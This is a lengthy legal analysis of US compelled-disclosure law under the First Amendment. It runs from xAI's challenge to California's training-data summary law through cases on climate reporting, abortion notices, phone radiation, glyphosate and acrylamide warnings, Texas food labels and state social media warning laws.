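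xAI has a stronger argument on two of the twelve topics. Developers must say how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and why they cleaned or modified the data. The nonprofit sees no controversy in either question, and often there is none, as when a developer deletes duplicate pages. But a developer that removes material it considers hateful or false is making a judgment, and explaining the removal could bring the disclosure closer to *X Corp.* Because the law requires only a high-level summary, a developer can probably answer in general terms without giving its definitions.

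At a hearing in February, xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients to argue that the details are trade secrets. The nonprofit replies that, having made this comparison, xAI cannot deny that the summary works like an ingredient label. The comparison helps California, but it does not defeat the claim of secrecy, since a food company can list its ingredients and still keep its recipe private. xAI also argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation. That argument does not depend on whether the summaries are commercial speech.

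According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, California told the appeals court that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency. An interest stated that generally is open to Kavanaugh's objection. The nonprofit's brief gives more specific reasons. For example, a business may want to know whether using a model could expose it to legal liability, and parents may care whether a chatbot's training data included images of child sexual abuse. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI.

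### Measured emissions and predicted risks

Nine days before that hearing, a different Ninth Circuit panel explained more clearly where commercial speech ends. The case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, concerns California's two climate disclosure laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), the business groups had argued that none of the required reports were commercial speech because they were not tied to any product, service or transaction. The panel accepted that argument for some of the reports and rejected it for others, with one judge partly dissenting.

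Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, held that disclosures of a company's emissions from its own operations and purchased energy are commercial speech. The figures are factual, and they matter to investors because high emissions may mean lower returns. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparison of the figures to "product warnings in capital markets". No company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. Nguyen applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the *Zauderer* test applied. She credited studies in which mandatory reporting of this kind reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

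She reached the opposite result for emissions from a company's suppliers and customers. The company does not control those sources, and she thought they were too loosely connected to its business for the figures to count as commercial speech. She therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the requirement probably failed it.

The other law, which required reports on climate-related financial risk, also probably failed strict scrutiny. Companies would have had to predict the effects of future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to consider how climate change should affect their business plans. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the majority regarded these predictions and assessments as subjective, value-laden judgments on a politically contested topic, made within a state-prescribed framework.

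The decision weakens xAI's claim, made eight months earlier, that the Ninth Circuit's approach "has no clear limiting principle". The panel refused to treat the reports as commercial speech, even though investors might well want to know about a company's climate risks. The decision also gives companies a good argument against having to publish forecasts of danger.

A summary of training data falls on the safer side of Nguyen's line. It describes what the developer has already done, and anyone with access to the files could check it. Although much of the data comes from other people, it is closer to purchased electricity than to a supplier's emissions, because the developer chose it and used it to build its own product.

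A statement that an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon is harder for the state to defend as commercial speech. It looks much more like the climate risk reports, because the developer has to predict what other people will do with its product and how well society's defenses will work. The statement is also less connected to the sale. A drug label warns the person who takes the drug, but most victims of a biological attack would never have bought anything from the developer. The state could answer that investors care about harm to outsiders because it can lead to lawsuits, as Nguyen accepted for emissions. That argument was not enough for the climate risk reports, because they required companies to make predictions.

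A legislature could reduce the difficulty by asking for measurements instead. How often a model answered dangerous questions in a specified test is a fact about the developer's own product, much as emissions are a fact about a company's factory. The legislature could also require the statement when a customer subscribes, so that it accompanies an offer. That timing would help most in the D.C. Circuit, where Randolph confined *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale, but it would not satisfy xAI, which would still object that the notice corrects no misleading advertisement.

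If a court classifies the risk statement as commercial speech, the state can say that it wants to prevent deaths, which is a far stronger interest than helping customers compare training data. xAI's own footnote makes an exception for health and safety warnings but not for ingredient lists. But the state can rely on that stronger interest under a lenient test only if the disclosure concerns something on the market. Assembly Bill 2013 covers only AI systems that the public can use. A law requiring a developer to report on a model it used only internally would be much harder to connect to a sale, even if that model were its most dangerous.

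## When a disputed risk stops being "factual and uncontroversial"

Even if a court treats a state's required warning as commercial speech, the state must show that the warning is "purely factual and uncontroversial" to get *Zauderer*'s lenient test. The Supreme Court had no reason to explain what makes a fact controversial when it decided that case in 1985, because nobody doubted that Philip Zauderer's clients would owe litigation costs if they lost. Lower courts have given conflicting answers since 2018, mostly in cases about chemicals, cell phones and cigarettes.

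### A notice about abortion

In 2015 California passed a law aimed at crisis pregnancy centers, which offer services such as ultrasounds and try to dissuade women from having abortions. The law required licensed centers to give clients a notice saying that the state provided free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and listing a phone number to call. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or *NIFLA*, the U.S. Supreme Court concluded by five votes to four that the law probably violated the First Amendment.

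Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion gave two reasons why *Zauderer* did not apply. The notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and one of those services was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice was accurate, so under this reasoning even a true required statement can be too controversial for the lenient test.

Thomas did not decide whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applies to a statement that falls outside *Zauderer*. He thought the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because the law exempted most of the clinics that serve low-income women and because California could have run its own information campaign. *NIFLA* therefore helps companies argue that *Zauderer* does not apply, but it does not establish that strict scrutiny applies instead.

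Unlicensed centers had to state, both on site and in their advertisements, that they had no medical license. Thomas assumed that *Zauderer* governed this second notice and still ruled against it. A billboard that said "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. California also had no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics. Thomas wrote that a disclosure must remedy a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical", and that the government has to prove this. That requirement could defeat a warning about a predicted danger even if nobody objected to its wording.

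### Warnings "long considered permissible"

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting for four justices, feared that the ruling would endanger ordinary disclosure laws, such as those that make hospitals tell parents about child car seats or require signs by elevators showing where the stairs are. Thomas responded in one sentence that the Court did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or undisputed factual disclosures about companies' products. Breyer replied that this disclaimer would probably invite lawsuits, because the majority had not explained how to tell a lawful warning from an unlawful one. The exception did not protect California's pregnancy notices, even though the state had justified them partly on health grounds.

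On a narrow reading, the exception protects only specific warnings that have existed for decades, such as those on cigarettes. A notice about phone radiation, social media or an AI model would not qualify. But age is an odd requirement for a safety warning, since every warning is new when it is first introduced. When Congress ordered the first cigarette warning in 1965, the Supreme Court did not yet protect commercial advertising, so part of the tradition that Thomas invoked developed when companies had no First Amendment claim to bring.

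A broader reading, which the Fourth Circuit adopted in the case about gun shop pamphlets, protects the general practice of warning people about dangerous products. The Ninth Circuit's *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a case about cell phones, quotes Thomas's sentence with a comma after "warnings" that he did not write. The added comma makes the sentence describe health and safety warnings in general as long permissible, whereas the original protects only the warnings that have long been permitted.

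Even the broader reading doesn't specify how well established the danger must be. Governments have long required warnings on poisons, but that practice does not show that they may require them on substances that could turn out to be harmless. Courts therefore have to decide what "uncontroversial" means for a new hazard.

### Political disputes and scientific disputes

"Uncontroversial" may refer to politics. Judge William Fletcher read *NIFLA* this way in the Ninth Circuit's cell phone opinion. He wrote that the pregnancy notice was controversial because it "took sides in a heated political controversy" and made the centers convey a message fundamentally at odds with their mission. He denied that a factual statement becomes controversial merely because someone can connect it to a controversial issue.

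"Controversial" could also mean that qualified experts disagree about whether a statement is correct. Scientists broadly agree that burning gasoline contributes to climate change, but the subject divides voters. Few voters have an opinion about whether a chemical in toast causes cancer, but scientists have disagreed about it. A court that considered only political disagreement might reject the statement about gasoline and accept the one about toast, while a court that considered only scientific disagreement would do the reverse. Warnings that social media harms teenagers could be controversial in both senses.

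The Fifth Circuit combined the two meanings in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2024). Tobacco companies had challenged a 2020 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule that required eleven new warnings with realistic color pictures, covering the top half of the front and back of every cigarette pack. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that a factual statement is controversial if its truth "is not settled or is overwhelmingly disproven", or if "the inherent nature of the subject raises a live, contentious political dispute".

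The formula depends on an unusual definition of "factual". Smith counted a statement as factual if it was falsifiable, meaning that evidence could in principle prove it wrong. He considered its accuracy separately, when asking whether it was "uncontroversial". On this view, if "this pill causes blindness" is false, or if nobody knows whether it is true, the statement is still factual but not uncontroversial.

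A company's dislike of a message does not make the message controversial, Smith added. If it did, Zauderer would have won, since he surely did not want to tell potential clients about costs. The tobacco companies objected that the pictures were emotional and ideological, but they never offered a good-faith argument that the warnings were untrue. The Fifth Circuit upheld the rule under *Zauderer*, and in November 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*.

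Smith's formula does not specify how much disagreement makes a truth "not settled". The opinion also leaves unclear whether political controversy counts, because it contains a shorter version of the formula, which 600 Camp's *No Big Tobacco* quotes, in which "uncontroversial" means only that nobody disputes the statement's accuracy in good faith. The difference hardly matters for cigarettes, but it could decide a case about a well-documented danger that the political parties argue over.

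### Cell phones in Berkeley

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how much radio-frequency energy a user's body may absorb from a phone. It set the limits in 1996, without proof that phones were dangerous, at roughly one-fiftieth of the level at which heating had harmed laboratory animals. Manufacturers generally tested phones assuming people carried them 10 to 15 millimeters from the body, in a holster or belt clip. The FCC required them to explain the necessary distance in the user manual. In its iPhone 3G manual, for example, Apple told owners that a phone in a pocket might exceed the guidelines.

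In 2015 Berkeley, California, concluded that few people read phone manuals and ordered retailers to give customers a three-sentence notice attributed to the city. The notice said that phones must meet federal exposure guidelines "to assure safety" and that people who carried a phone in a pocket or bra while it was connected to a wireless network "may exceed the federal guidelines for exposure to RF radiation". It then referred customers to the manual. An earlier version also said that the potential risk was greater for children, but a trial judge blocked that sentence because it conflicted with federal law.

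CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, argued that nobody had proved the radiation harmful. Fletcher accepted that the evidence before the trial judge contained no such proof but considered this "beside the point". The FCC had known there was no proof when it adopted the limits, and Berkeley was only repeating what the FCC already made manufacturers disclose. He found each sentence of the notice literally true and thought the first was "largely reassuring". As Courthouse News reported, he also found the notice uncontroversial, because it did not force retailers to take sides. The Ninth Circuit voted two to one not to block the ordinance.

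Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part, thought the majority had missed the overall message of Berkeley's notice, that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe. The FCC's statements support her. The agency had written that exposure well above its limit "should not create an unsafe condition", and the notice did not mention this safety margin. Friedland also worried that too many warnings about minor risks would lead people to ignore the important ones.

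San Francisco had already lost in court over a more direct warning about the same radiation. Its fact sheet said the World Health Organization had classified the radiation as a "possible carcinogen" while studies continued. That was mostly accurate, but a trial judge thought it left the impression that phones were dangerous and had escaped regulation. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the sheet was "misleading and controversial". Berkeley's notice did better because it described a federal guideline and made no claim about cancer. A city can copy that approach only if a federal agency has already adopted a guideline.

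### Cancer warnings on food

Most of the litigation over disputed science concerns Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986. The law requires the state to publish a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer" or reproductive harm. A business with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical, or pay up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Private citizens can sue to enforce the law. A business can avoid the warning by proving that its product poses no significant risk, which for cancer means no more than one additional case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. But it may have to pay to prove this in court, so many businesses would rather print the warning.

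Acrylamide, which forms when people fry, bake or roast starchy foods, is on the list. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal National Toxicology Program and the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had all classified it as some kind of carcinogen. To dispute the risk, the California Chamber of Commerce could cite the American Cancer Society, the National Cancer Institute and an epidemiologist who had reviewed 56 studies.

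In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit kept in place a preliminary injunction against the acrylamide warning. It found a "robust disagreement by reputable scientific sources" and wrote that the warning favored one side of an unresolved debate. The judges also thought the word "known" would mislead shoppers, who would not know its technical meaning under Proposition 65. Unlike in the Berkeley case, the judges did not require a political dispute to consider the warning controversial. They left open whether the government could compel an accurate but controversial statement if it had a strong enough reason.

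### What scientists concluded about glyphosate

Glyphosate, the main active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, has been sold since 1974 and is the world's most widely used herbicide. In March 2015, a working group of 17 scientists from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) met for eight days to classify glyphosate and other chemicals by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. The group found "limited evidence" that glyphosate causes cancer in humans and "sufficient evidence" that it does in laboratory animals, so under IARC's rules it was classified as "probably carcinogenic to humans".

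IARC assesses hazards, not risks. A substance is a hazard if it can cause cancer at some level of exposure, however high. Risk is the likelihood of cancer at the levels people actually encounter. A substance can therefore be a hazard but pose little risk to someone who sprays it on a garden twice a year.

The EPA disagreed with IARC even about the hazard. It concluded in 2017 that the data did not support a cancer-causing process for glyphosate, and in 2019 that glyphosate was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". It criticized IARC for considering only some of the relevant studies, including inappropriate ones on animals such as worms and fish, and not submitting its work to outside reviewers. Regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea also thought glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. California's own Office of Environmental Health Hazard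 Assessment had twice reached a similar conclusion when it studied glyphosate in drinking water, most recently in 2007.

The same office nevertheless put glyphosate on the Proposition 65 list in July 2017, because state law required it to add substances that IARC lists as carcinogens. Farm groups and Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, sued that November.

### Five versions of one warning

The lawsuit led to the Ninth Circuit's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). Over about five years, California defended the standard warning and then four replacements, and judges rejected them all.

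| Version | What it told buyers | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | Glyphosate is "known to the State of California to cause cancer" | Buyers would not understand the legal meaning of "known" |
| First replacement | California law lists glyphosate "as causing cancer" | The message was essentially the same, and a link to a website could not correct it |
| Second replacement | IARC found a cancer hazard, but the EPA "tentatively concluded in a draft document" that there was none | The evidence looked evenly balanced, or tilted toward cancer |
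| Third replacement | California had determined that glyphosate was "known to cause cancer" because of IARC's finding, but the EPA thought cancer unlikely | It still used "known" and still favored one side |
| 2022 regulation | IARC considered glyphosate probably carcinogenic, the EPA and "other authorities" did not, and several factors affected a user's "potential risk" | It implied an even split and mentioned a risk that no agency had found |

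Early in the case, the trial judge, William Shubb, suggested warning language that would give buyers more context about the debate. California's lawyers refused, saying it would "dilute" the warning, and offered something similar only after he had ruled against the state.

The state's best attempt, the 2022 version, dropped "known", reported IARC's view and the EPA's side by side, and added that other authorities agreed with the EPA. Judge Consuelo Callahan, writing for herself and Judge Patrick Bumatay, accepted that each sentence might be true but rejected the warning because its overall message was still that glyphosate is unsafe.

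Some of her objections concern wording that California could have fixed. "Other authorities have made similar determinations" omits that nearly every regulator disagrees with IARC. "Your potential risk" suggests that somebody has found a risk. The state could have written that most regulators who studied glyphosate think it unlikely to cause cancer, and that IARC had identified only a hazard, but a gardener might then reasonably wonder why the bottle carried a warning.

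California asked Callahan to let the trial judge consider the 2022 version first, but she refused, saying that no further evidence could cure its defects. She explained that new wording could not change the fact that "a deep scientific debate still exists". The warning also still required companies to deliver a message they fundamentally disagreed with.

This is the least persuasive part of her opinion. Scientists disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer, but nobody disputed that IARC had classified it as a probable carcinogen or that the EPA had disagreed. A warning could therefore have reported the disagreement without saying anything disputed. Callahan was right that accurate sentences can add up to a misleading message, but that is a reason to check how readers would understand a particular warning, and further evidence could have shown this. By treating the scientific debate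 as enough to disqualify the warning, she left little room for warnings that attribute their claims to a source whenever experts disagree about a substance.

Judge Mary Schroeder made a similar point in dissent, writing that the majority had apparently rejected the warning because of the same disagreement that the warning disclosed. She would have sent the case back to Shubb. She also noted that the Ninth Circuit had read the notice in the Berkeley case sentence by sentence, and that Callahan was following Friedland's dissent from that decision. Callahan distinguished Berkeley's notice because it restated an undisputed federal requirement, while California's warning repeated a "hotly disputed scientific finding". That distinction is real, but it doesn't explain why one court should read a notice sentence by sentence and another should judge the overall impression. Berkeley's notice might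 well have failed under Callahan's method.

### Losing under intermediate scrutiny

The companies won without strict scrutiny. After deciding that *Zauderer* did not apply, Callahan applied *Central Hudson*'s intermediate test. She accepted that protecting Californians' health is a substantial interest, but concluded that a warning about a risk no regulator had confirmed, or a hazard only a small part of the scientific community recognized, did not directly advance it. California could also publicize its view on its own website or in an advertising campaign instead of using the companies. The ruling upheld a permanent injunction, so it decided the merits, while most decisions on compelled disclosure are only predictions about who will win.

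The result weakens the argument that companies need strict scrutiny to protect them from speculative warnings. At least in the Ninth Circuit, courts applying the intermediate test already block a warning if most expert agencies think the danger unlikely. Strict scrutiny would matter more for better-supported warnings, where a state could meet *Central Hudson* but might have trouble proving that it had no less restrictive option.

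Schroeder thought the 2022 warning arguably met *Central Hudson* as well. Businesses that followed federal workplace labeling rules for glyphosate did not need a separate Proposition 65 warning, and the law did not require any particular wording. She also questioned how much weight the EPA's view deserved. In June 2022, another Ninth Circuit panel had set aside part of the agency's decision on glyphosate because substantial evidence did not support the agency's conclusion about cancer. The EPA stood by that conclusion but promised to explain its reasoning better. Callahan thought the panel's ruling had little bearing on the First Amendment question. That is hard to accept, because her finding of controversy rested partly on the EPA's view. Even if she had ignored the EPA, though, the other regulators' findings would have remained.

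### Texas quotes foreign regulators

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 25, requires warnings based on other governments' judgments. It covers 44 dyes, preservatives and other additives that federal rules allow. According to DLA Piper (2026), packages containing any of them must carry a conspicuous warning that an ingredient is "not recommended for human consumption" by the responsible regulator in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United Kingdom. The label does not identify the ingredient or the regulator. Companies that omit the warning face penalties of $50,000 a day.

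The American Beverage Association and three other trade groups sued Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton. According to Haynes Boone's *What's Happening with Warnings on Texas Food Labels*, they argue that the label is false because the foreign authorities have not all banned these ingredients or classified them as "not recommended for human consumption". On February 11, 2026, Judge Alan Albright issued a preliminary injunction in *American Beverage Association v. Paxton*, finding, among other things, that the law was not narrowly tailored. Nine days later, the Texas health department exempted ingredients that federal agencies consider safe. JD Supra's *Product Liability and Mass Tort Monitor* (2026) notes that most of the 44 listed ingredients fit that description. The exemption would reduce the burden on companies, but it also makes it harder for the state to argue that every ingredient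 on the list is dangerous.

Paxton appealed to the Fifth Circuit in March. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports the trade groups, Texas argues that the label is literally true and, under *R.J. Reynolds*, uncontroversial unless it touches a national political debate. The state reportedly reads "not recommended" to include cases where a foreign authority has shown only "agnosticism, indifference, or inaction". It also argues that the trade groups cannot sue on their members' behalf.

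The foundation answers that nutrition is a subject of national political debate, and that shoppers will think the label means foreign regulators consider the food poisonous. It also challenges *R.J. Reynolds*. Smith's explanation of what makes a disclosure controversial relied on *NetChoice v. Paxton*, a Fifth Circuit decision about social media disclosures that the Supreme Court vacated in July 2024, just over three months after he wrote. A vacated decision is no longer a precedent, so the foundation wants the judges to reconsider what "uncontroversial" means.

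That argument is only partly convincing. Smith used *NetChoice* mainly to show that a connection to politics isn't enough to make a statement controversial, and that conclusion has lost some of its support. The other half of his formula, that a statement is controversial if its truth is unsettled, does not depend on *NetChoice*. The Supreme Court vacated *NetChoice*, but four months later it declined to review *R.J. Reynolds*, leaving that decision in place.

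Texas may lose under *R.J. Reynolds* anyway. Most people would read "not recommended for human consumption" as advice not to eat something, rather than as the absence of an endorsement. If a foreign regulator permits an additive and has never advised against it, the label misleads shoppers about that regulator's position. The court could find the label misleading without deciding how much scientific disagreement is too much. The Fifth Circuit had not ruled when the foundation filed its brief on August 10, 2026. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* also supports the trade groups.

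### Whether a few dissenters can block a warning

Schroeder worried that companies would learn from *Wheat Growers* to manufacture controversy, as tobacco companies had done by paying for studies that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Callahan replied in a footnote that the concern might have "some validity", but that nobody had shown the glyphosate debate was artificial. Schroeder's objection could also be raised against Martin Redish's test, under which a company wins if it can reasonably dispute the warning.

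She had a good answer on the facts. In *Wheat Growers*, IARC's finding supported the warning, but nearly every other body that had studied glyphosate agreed with the companies. The case shows that one agency's finding may not be enough to justify a warning, but not that one skeptical agency can prevent a warning that all the others support.

Her reasoning goes beyond the facts of the case, though, and she gave two versions of it. In one footnote she called the warning controversial because the companies disagreed with it and most of the authorities agreed with the companies. Elsewhere she wrote that "a genuine, scientific controversy" is enough to take a Proposition 65 warning outside *Zauderer*. If ten agencies studied a new solvent and nine concluded that it causes cancer, the manufacturer would lose under the footnote because most authorities reject its view. It might win under the broader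 statement if the tenth agency had serious reasons for its doubts. Callahan added that "uncontroversial" does not mean "unanimous", but did not say how large a majority is enough.

The acrylamide case gives critics more reason to worry. The court blocked the warning even though three major public bodies had classified the chemical as some kind of carcinogen. The dispute was genuine, since respected cancer organizations as well as consultants supported the companies' side. But under the ruling, the government can lose *Zauderer*'s protection even when several expert agencies support its position.

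Callahan acknowledged that waiting for certainty can be dangerous, but she considered evolving science "all the more reason to provide robust First Amendment protections". Under her approach, as under Redish's test, the government would have to wait longest to require warnings about new hazards.

States have some ways around the problem. They can speak in their own name at any stage, or require companies to repeat an official exposure limit, as Berkeley did. They can also write a label that describes the evidence without stating a conclusion, although a judge following Callahan might still object to the overall message.

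Under a better rule, courts would ask whether experts seriously dispute the particular statement on the label, and whether an ordinary reader would take it to mean more than the evidence supports. California would still have lost on four of its five glyphosate texts, and perhaps on the fifth because of the word "risk". But it could have tried again with an accurate account of the disagreement, and would then have had to meet only *Zauderer*'s other conditions, including justifying the requirement for such a weak warning.

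### How cigarette warnings changed

Congress made the cigarette warning more definite as the evidence of harm grew. The first version, in 1965, was "Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". Four years later Congress changed it to "The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health". In 1984 it ordered four rotating warnings, still under the Surgeon General's name, one of which stated that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema. A 2009 law called for nine new warnings without the Surgeon General's name, including "Cigarettes cause cancer" and "Smoking can kill you".

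In *R.J. Reynolds*, the tobacco companies described the 1984 warnings as factual and uncontroversial, though their industry had spent decades denying such claims. A judge in the 1950s might have found a dispute about smoking and lung cancer, but that dispute is now over. "Uncontroversial" therefore describes the state of the evidence at a particular time, and a warning that fails today can become lawful later with the same wording.

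The evidence for each claim about a product also develops separately. In a 2014 report, the Surgeon General attributed eleven more diseases to smoking, and the FDA used that report to write warnings about type 2 diabetes and cataracts. Those warnings are much newer than the one about lung cancer, but they passed the Fifth Circuit's test because the companies did not contest the findings. If the companies had produced serious evidence against the link to cataracts, the court could have struck down that warning and kept the rest.

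Agreement about the science did not end the litigation. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck down an earlier set of pictures, which included a dead body and a crying woman, because it thought they were meant to provoke emotion and because the FDA had no evidence that they would reduce smoking. The 2020 set survived the First Amendment challenge, but on August 18, 2026 the Fifth Circuit kept it on hold because of limits Congress had placed on the FDA's authority, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026). Until new warnings take effect, manufacturers must keep printing the ones from 1984.

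## Mental health warnings on social media as the closest test

The lawsuits over mental health warnings on social media are the nearest precedent for warnings about AI because, unlike cigarettes and weedkiller, social media posts are speech and a chatbot's answers may be. Social media and AI are also both new, and researchers disagree about how harmful they are.

In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the U.S. Surgeon General, called for a label that would link social media to "significant mental health harms" among adolescents. *A Warning Against Warning Labels on Social Media Platforms* (Calvert, 2025) recounts that 42 state attorneys general backed him that September. Bloomberg Law's *States Move to Add Mental Health Warning Labels to Social Media* (2025) describes labels as gaining support after courts blocked state laws on age verification and parental consent. Clay Calvert, who writes for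 the American Enterprise Institute, thinks legislators who could not restrict the platforms' speech decided to make them carry the government's message instead.

### What Colorado wanted minors to read

Colorado's law, passed in 2024, covers social media platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state. Platforms must give users under 18 information that helps those users understand "the impact of social media on the developing brain" and on their mental and physical health. The information must be based on peer-reviewed articles or on a "resource bank" of research that the law required the state's education department to assemble.

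A platform could design its own way to deliver the information, guided by standards from a state official. Or it could show a pop-up to any minor who had spent an hour on the platform that day or was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeat it at least every 30 minutes. The fine was up to $20,000 per violation, and each affected consumer counted as a separate violation.

Colorado let platforms choose the wording, so the requirement resembles a compelled self-assessment more than a scripted warning. The state's lawyers stressed this flexibility, but Judge William Martínez gave it no weight in *NetChoice v. Weiser*, the trade association's challenge to the law. He reasoned that whatever words a platform chose, it would have to convey Colorado's belief that heavy use may be risky. The text is less one-sided than that, since it refers to "impact" rather than "harm", and a platform might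 have complied with a balanced summary that included the benefits.

### Why the law failed

Martínez blocked the requirement on November 6, 2025, eight weeks before it was due to take effect. The central question in the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) is whether the required notice is commercial speech. Colorado said it was, arguing that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial because users give their attention and data in exchange for the service, and the platform sells these to advertisers.

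The judge looked at the notice instead of the relationship. He applied three factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983): whether a statement is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive for making it. The notice met none of them, because it was not an advertisement, it concerned social media in general, and platforms had a financial reason not to show it.

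This reasoning would apply to far too many warnings. "Smoking causes lung cancer" isn't an advertisement either, it names no brand, and no cigarette company wants to print it. Yet courts treat cigarette warnings as commercial speech because they accompany a product for sale.

Martínez's second reason does distinguish platforms from cigarettes. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Martínez compared a curated feed to a newspaper's editorial page, which does not become commercial speech just because the newspaper is for sale. Colorado relied on a Fifth Circuit decision that classified health warnings Texas had ordered for pornographic websites as commercial speech and likened the sites' landing pages to the entrance of a strip club. Martínez replied that nothing in that decision suggested the sites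 curated a feed for each visitor. The case would have helped Colorado little anyway, because the Fifth Circuit found the Texas warnings unconstitutional even as commercial speech.

Colorado's law predictably fell short under strict scrutiny. Martínez accepted that the state has a compelling interest in informing young people about the risks of excessive use. But he reasoned that it could have rewarded platforms for giving the information voluntarily, or given it to minors itself, as it was already preparing to do with the resource bank. Colorado answered that a school lesson is no substitute for a message at the moment of use, but Martínez noted that it had offered no evidence of this. He added that even if compulsion worked somewhat better, government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress toward its goals, quoting a Supreme Court decision on violent video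 games.

Colorado's argument about timing deserved more consideration than it got. A web page from the education department will not reach a 14-year-old scrolling at one in the morning. If courts always treat the government's ability to publish the same facts elsewhere as a less restrictive alternative, hardly any warning can pass strict scrutiny, and a state would need solid evidence that the message's timing and placement matter.

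The order does not resolve the dispute over the scientific evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*, reads the order as also finding that the information was not purely factual and uncontroversial. Martínez did call the required statements opinions on matters of scientific and political concern, but only to show that they were not commercial speech, which was his sole reason for rejecting *Zauderer*. If an appeals court disagrees with him about commercial speech, the dispute over the evidence will still be undecided.

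### The appeal

Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit in December 2025. In July 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups filed a brief arguing that the law "would compel a message that is neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). That argument would make *Zauderer* inapplicable even if the Tenth Circuit considered the notice commercial. The center doesn't oppose disclosure as such, since it published Branum's guide to writing transparency laws that survive in court.

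The injunction was evidently still in force in mid-November, when NetChoice relied on it in a new lawsuit, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. Part of its legal basis has weakened, however. Martínez twice cited a 2025 trial court decision against an Ohio law that restricted minors' use of social media, including for the comparison with newspapers, but the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in June 2026. In *netchoice*, a series of critical posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis complain that the majority opinion opens with pages about harm to children and omits the evidence on the other side. The ruling does not bind the Tenth Circuit, and Ohio's law restricted access rather than requiring a warning.

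### Three more states

NetChoice has brought similar challenges in Minnesota, California and New York. It sued California in October 2026 (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*) and New York on November 13, according to the association's announcement (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

| Law | What users would read | Whose message it appears to be | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
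| Minnesota, first version (February 2026) | "Social media use may negatively impact your mental health", or one of some 40 alternatives | No source named | Withdrawn after NetChoice sued |
| Minnesota, current version (June 2026) | "Some studies have shown that too much social media use is linked to" symptoms such as anxiety and depression | The State of Minnesota | On hold since July 1, with no reported ruling |
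| California, Assembly Bill 56 | Social media may benefit some young users but is associated with "significant mental health harms" and has not been proven safe for them | The Surgeon General | Lawsuit pending |
| New York, Senate Bill 4505 | A warning about the platform's addictive features | The state writes it ("state-scripted", in NetChoice's words) | Lawsuit pending |

Minnesota's two versions show how much a case can change depending on whether a warning is scripted for the company or attributed to the state. The first edition of *Minnesota Social Media Mental Health Warning Label Guidelines* included "This platform is designed to keep you scrolling." With no source named, the sentence reads as the company's admission. After NetChoice sued, the Minnesota Department of Health (2026) replaced all the warnings with a single text that begins "THE STATE OF MINNESOTA REQUIRES THIS MESSAGE"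 and ends with the number of a crisis line.

In its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), NetChoice still argues that users could mistake the warning for the platforms' own view, but now says this would happen if the state changed its guidance again. The worry has some basis. The statute, printed in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025), requires the health commissioner to base the label on "current evidence" and revise it as appropriate, and exempts the commissioner from the state's usual rulemaking procedure. The commissioner can therefore keep the label up to date with the research, but platforms get no chance to comment before the wording changes.

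NetChoice's claim that Minnesota prevents platforms from responding to the warning is weaker. The statute bars "extraneous information in the warning label" that makes the label less visible. On its face, that leaves a platform free to dispute the warning elsewhere on the same page.

Minnesota's law was due to take effect on July 1 but is on hold while the case proceeds, according to *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (Hoggard, 2026). In August the state was still asking the judge to reject NetChoice's challenge. California's label also names a source, but it will be harder to defend because California is in the Ninth Circuit, whose glyphosate ruling rejected a warning that accurately attributed a disputed finding to a respected agency.

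### The states' case and the state of the evidence

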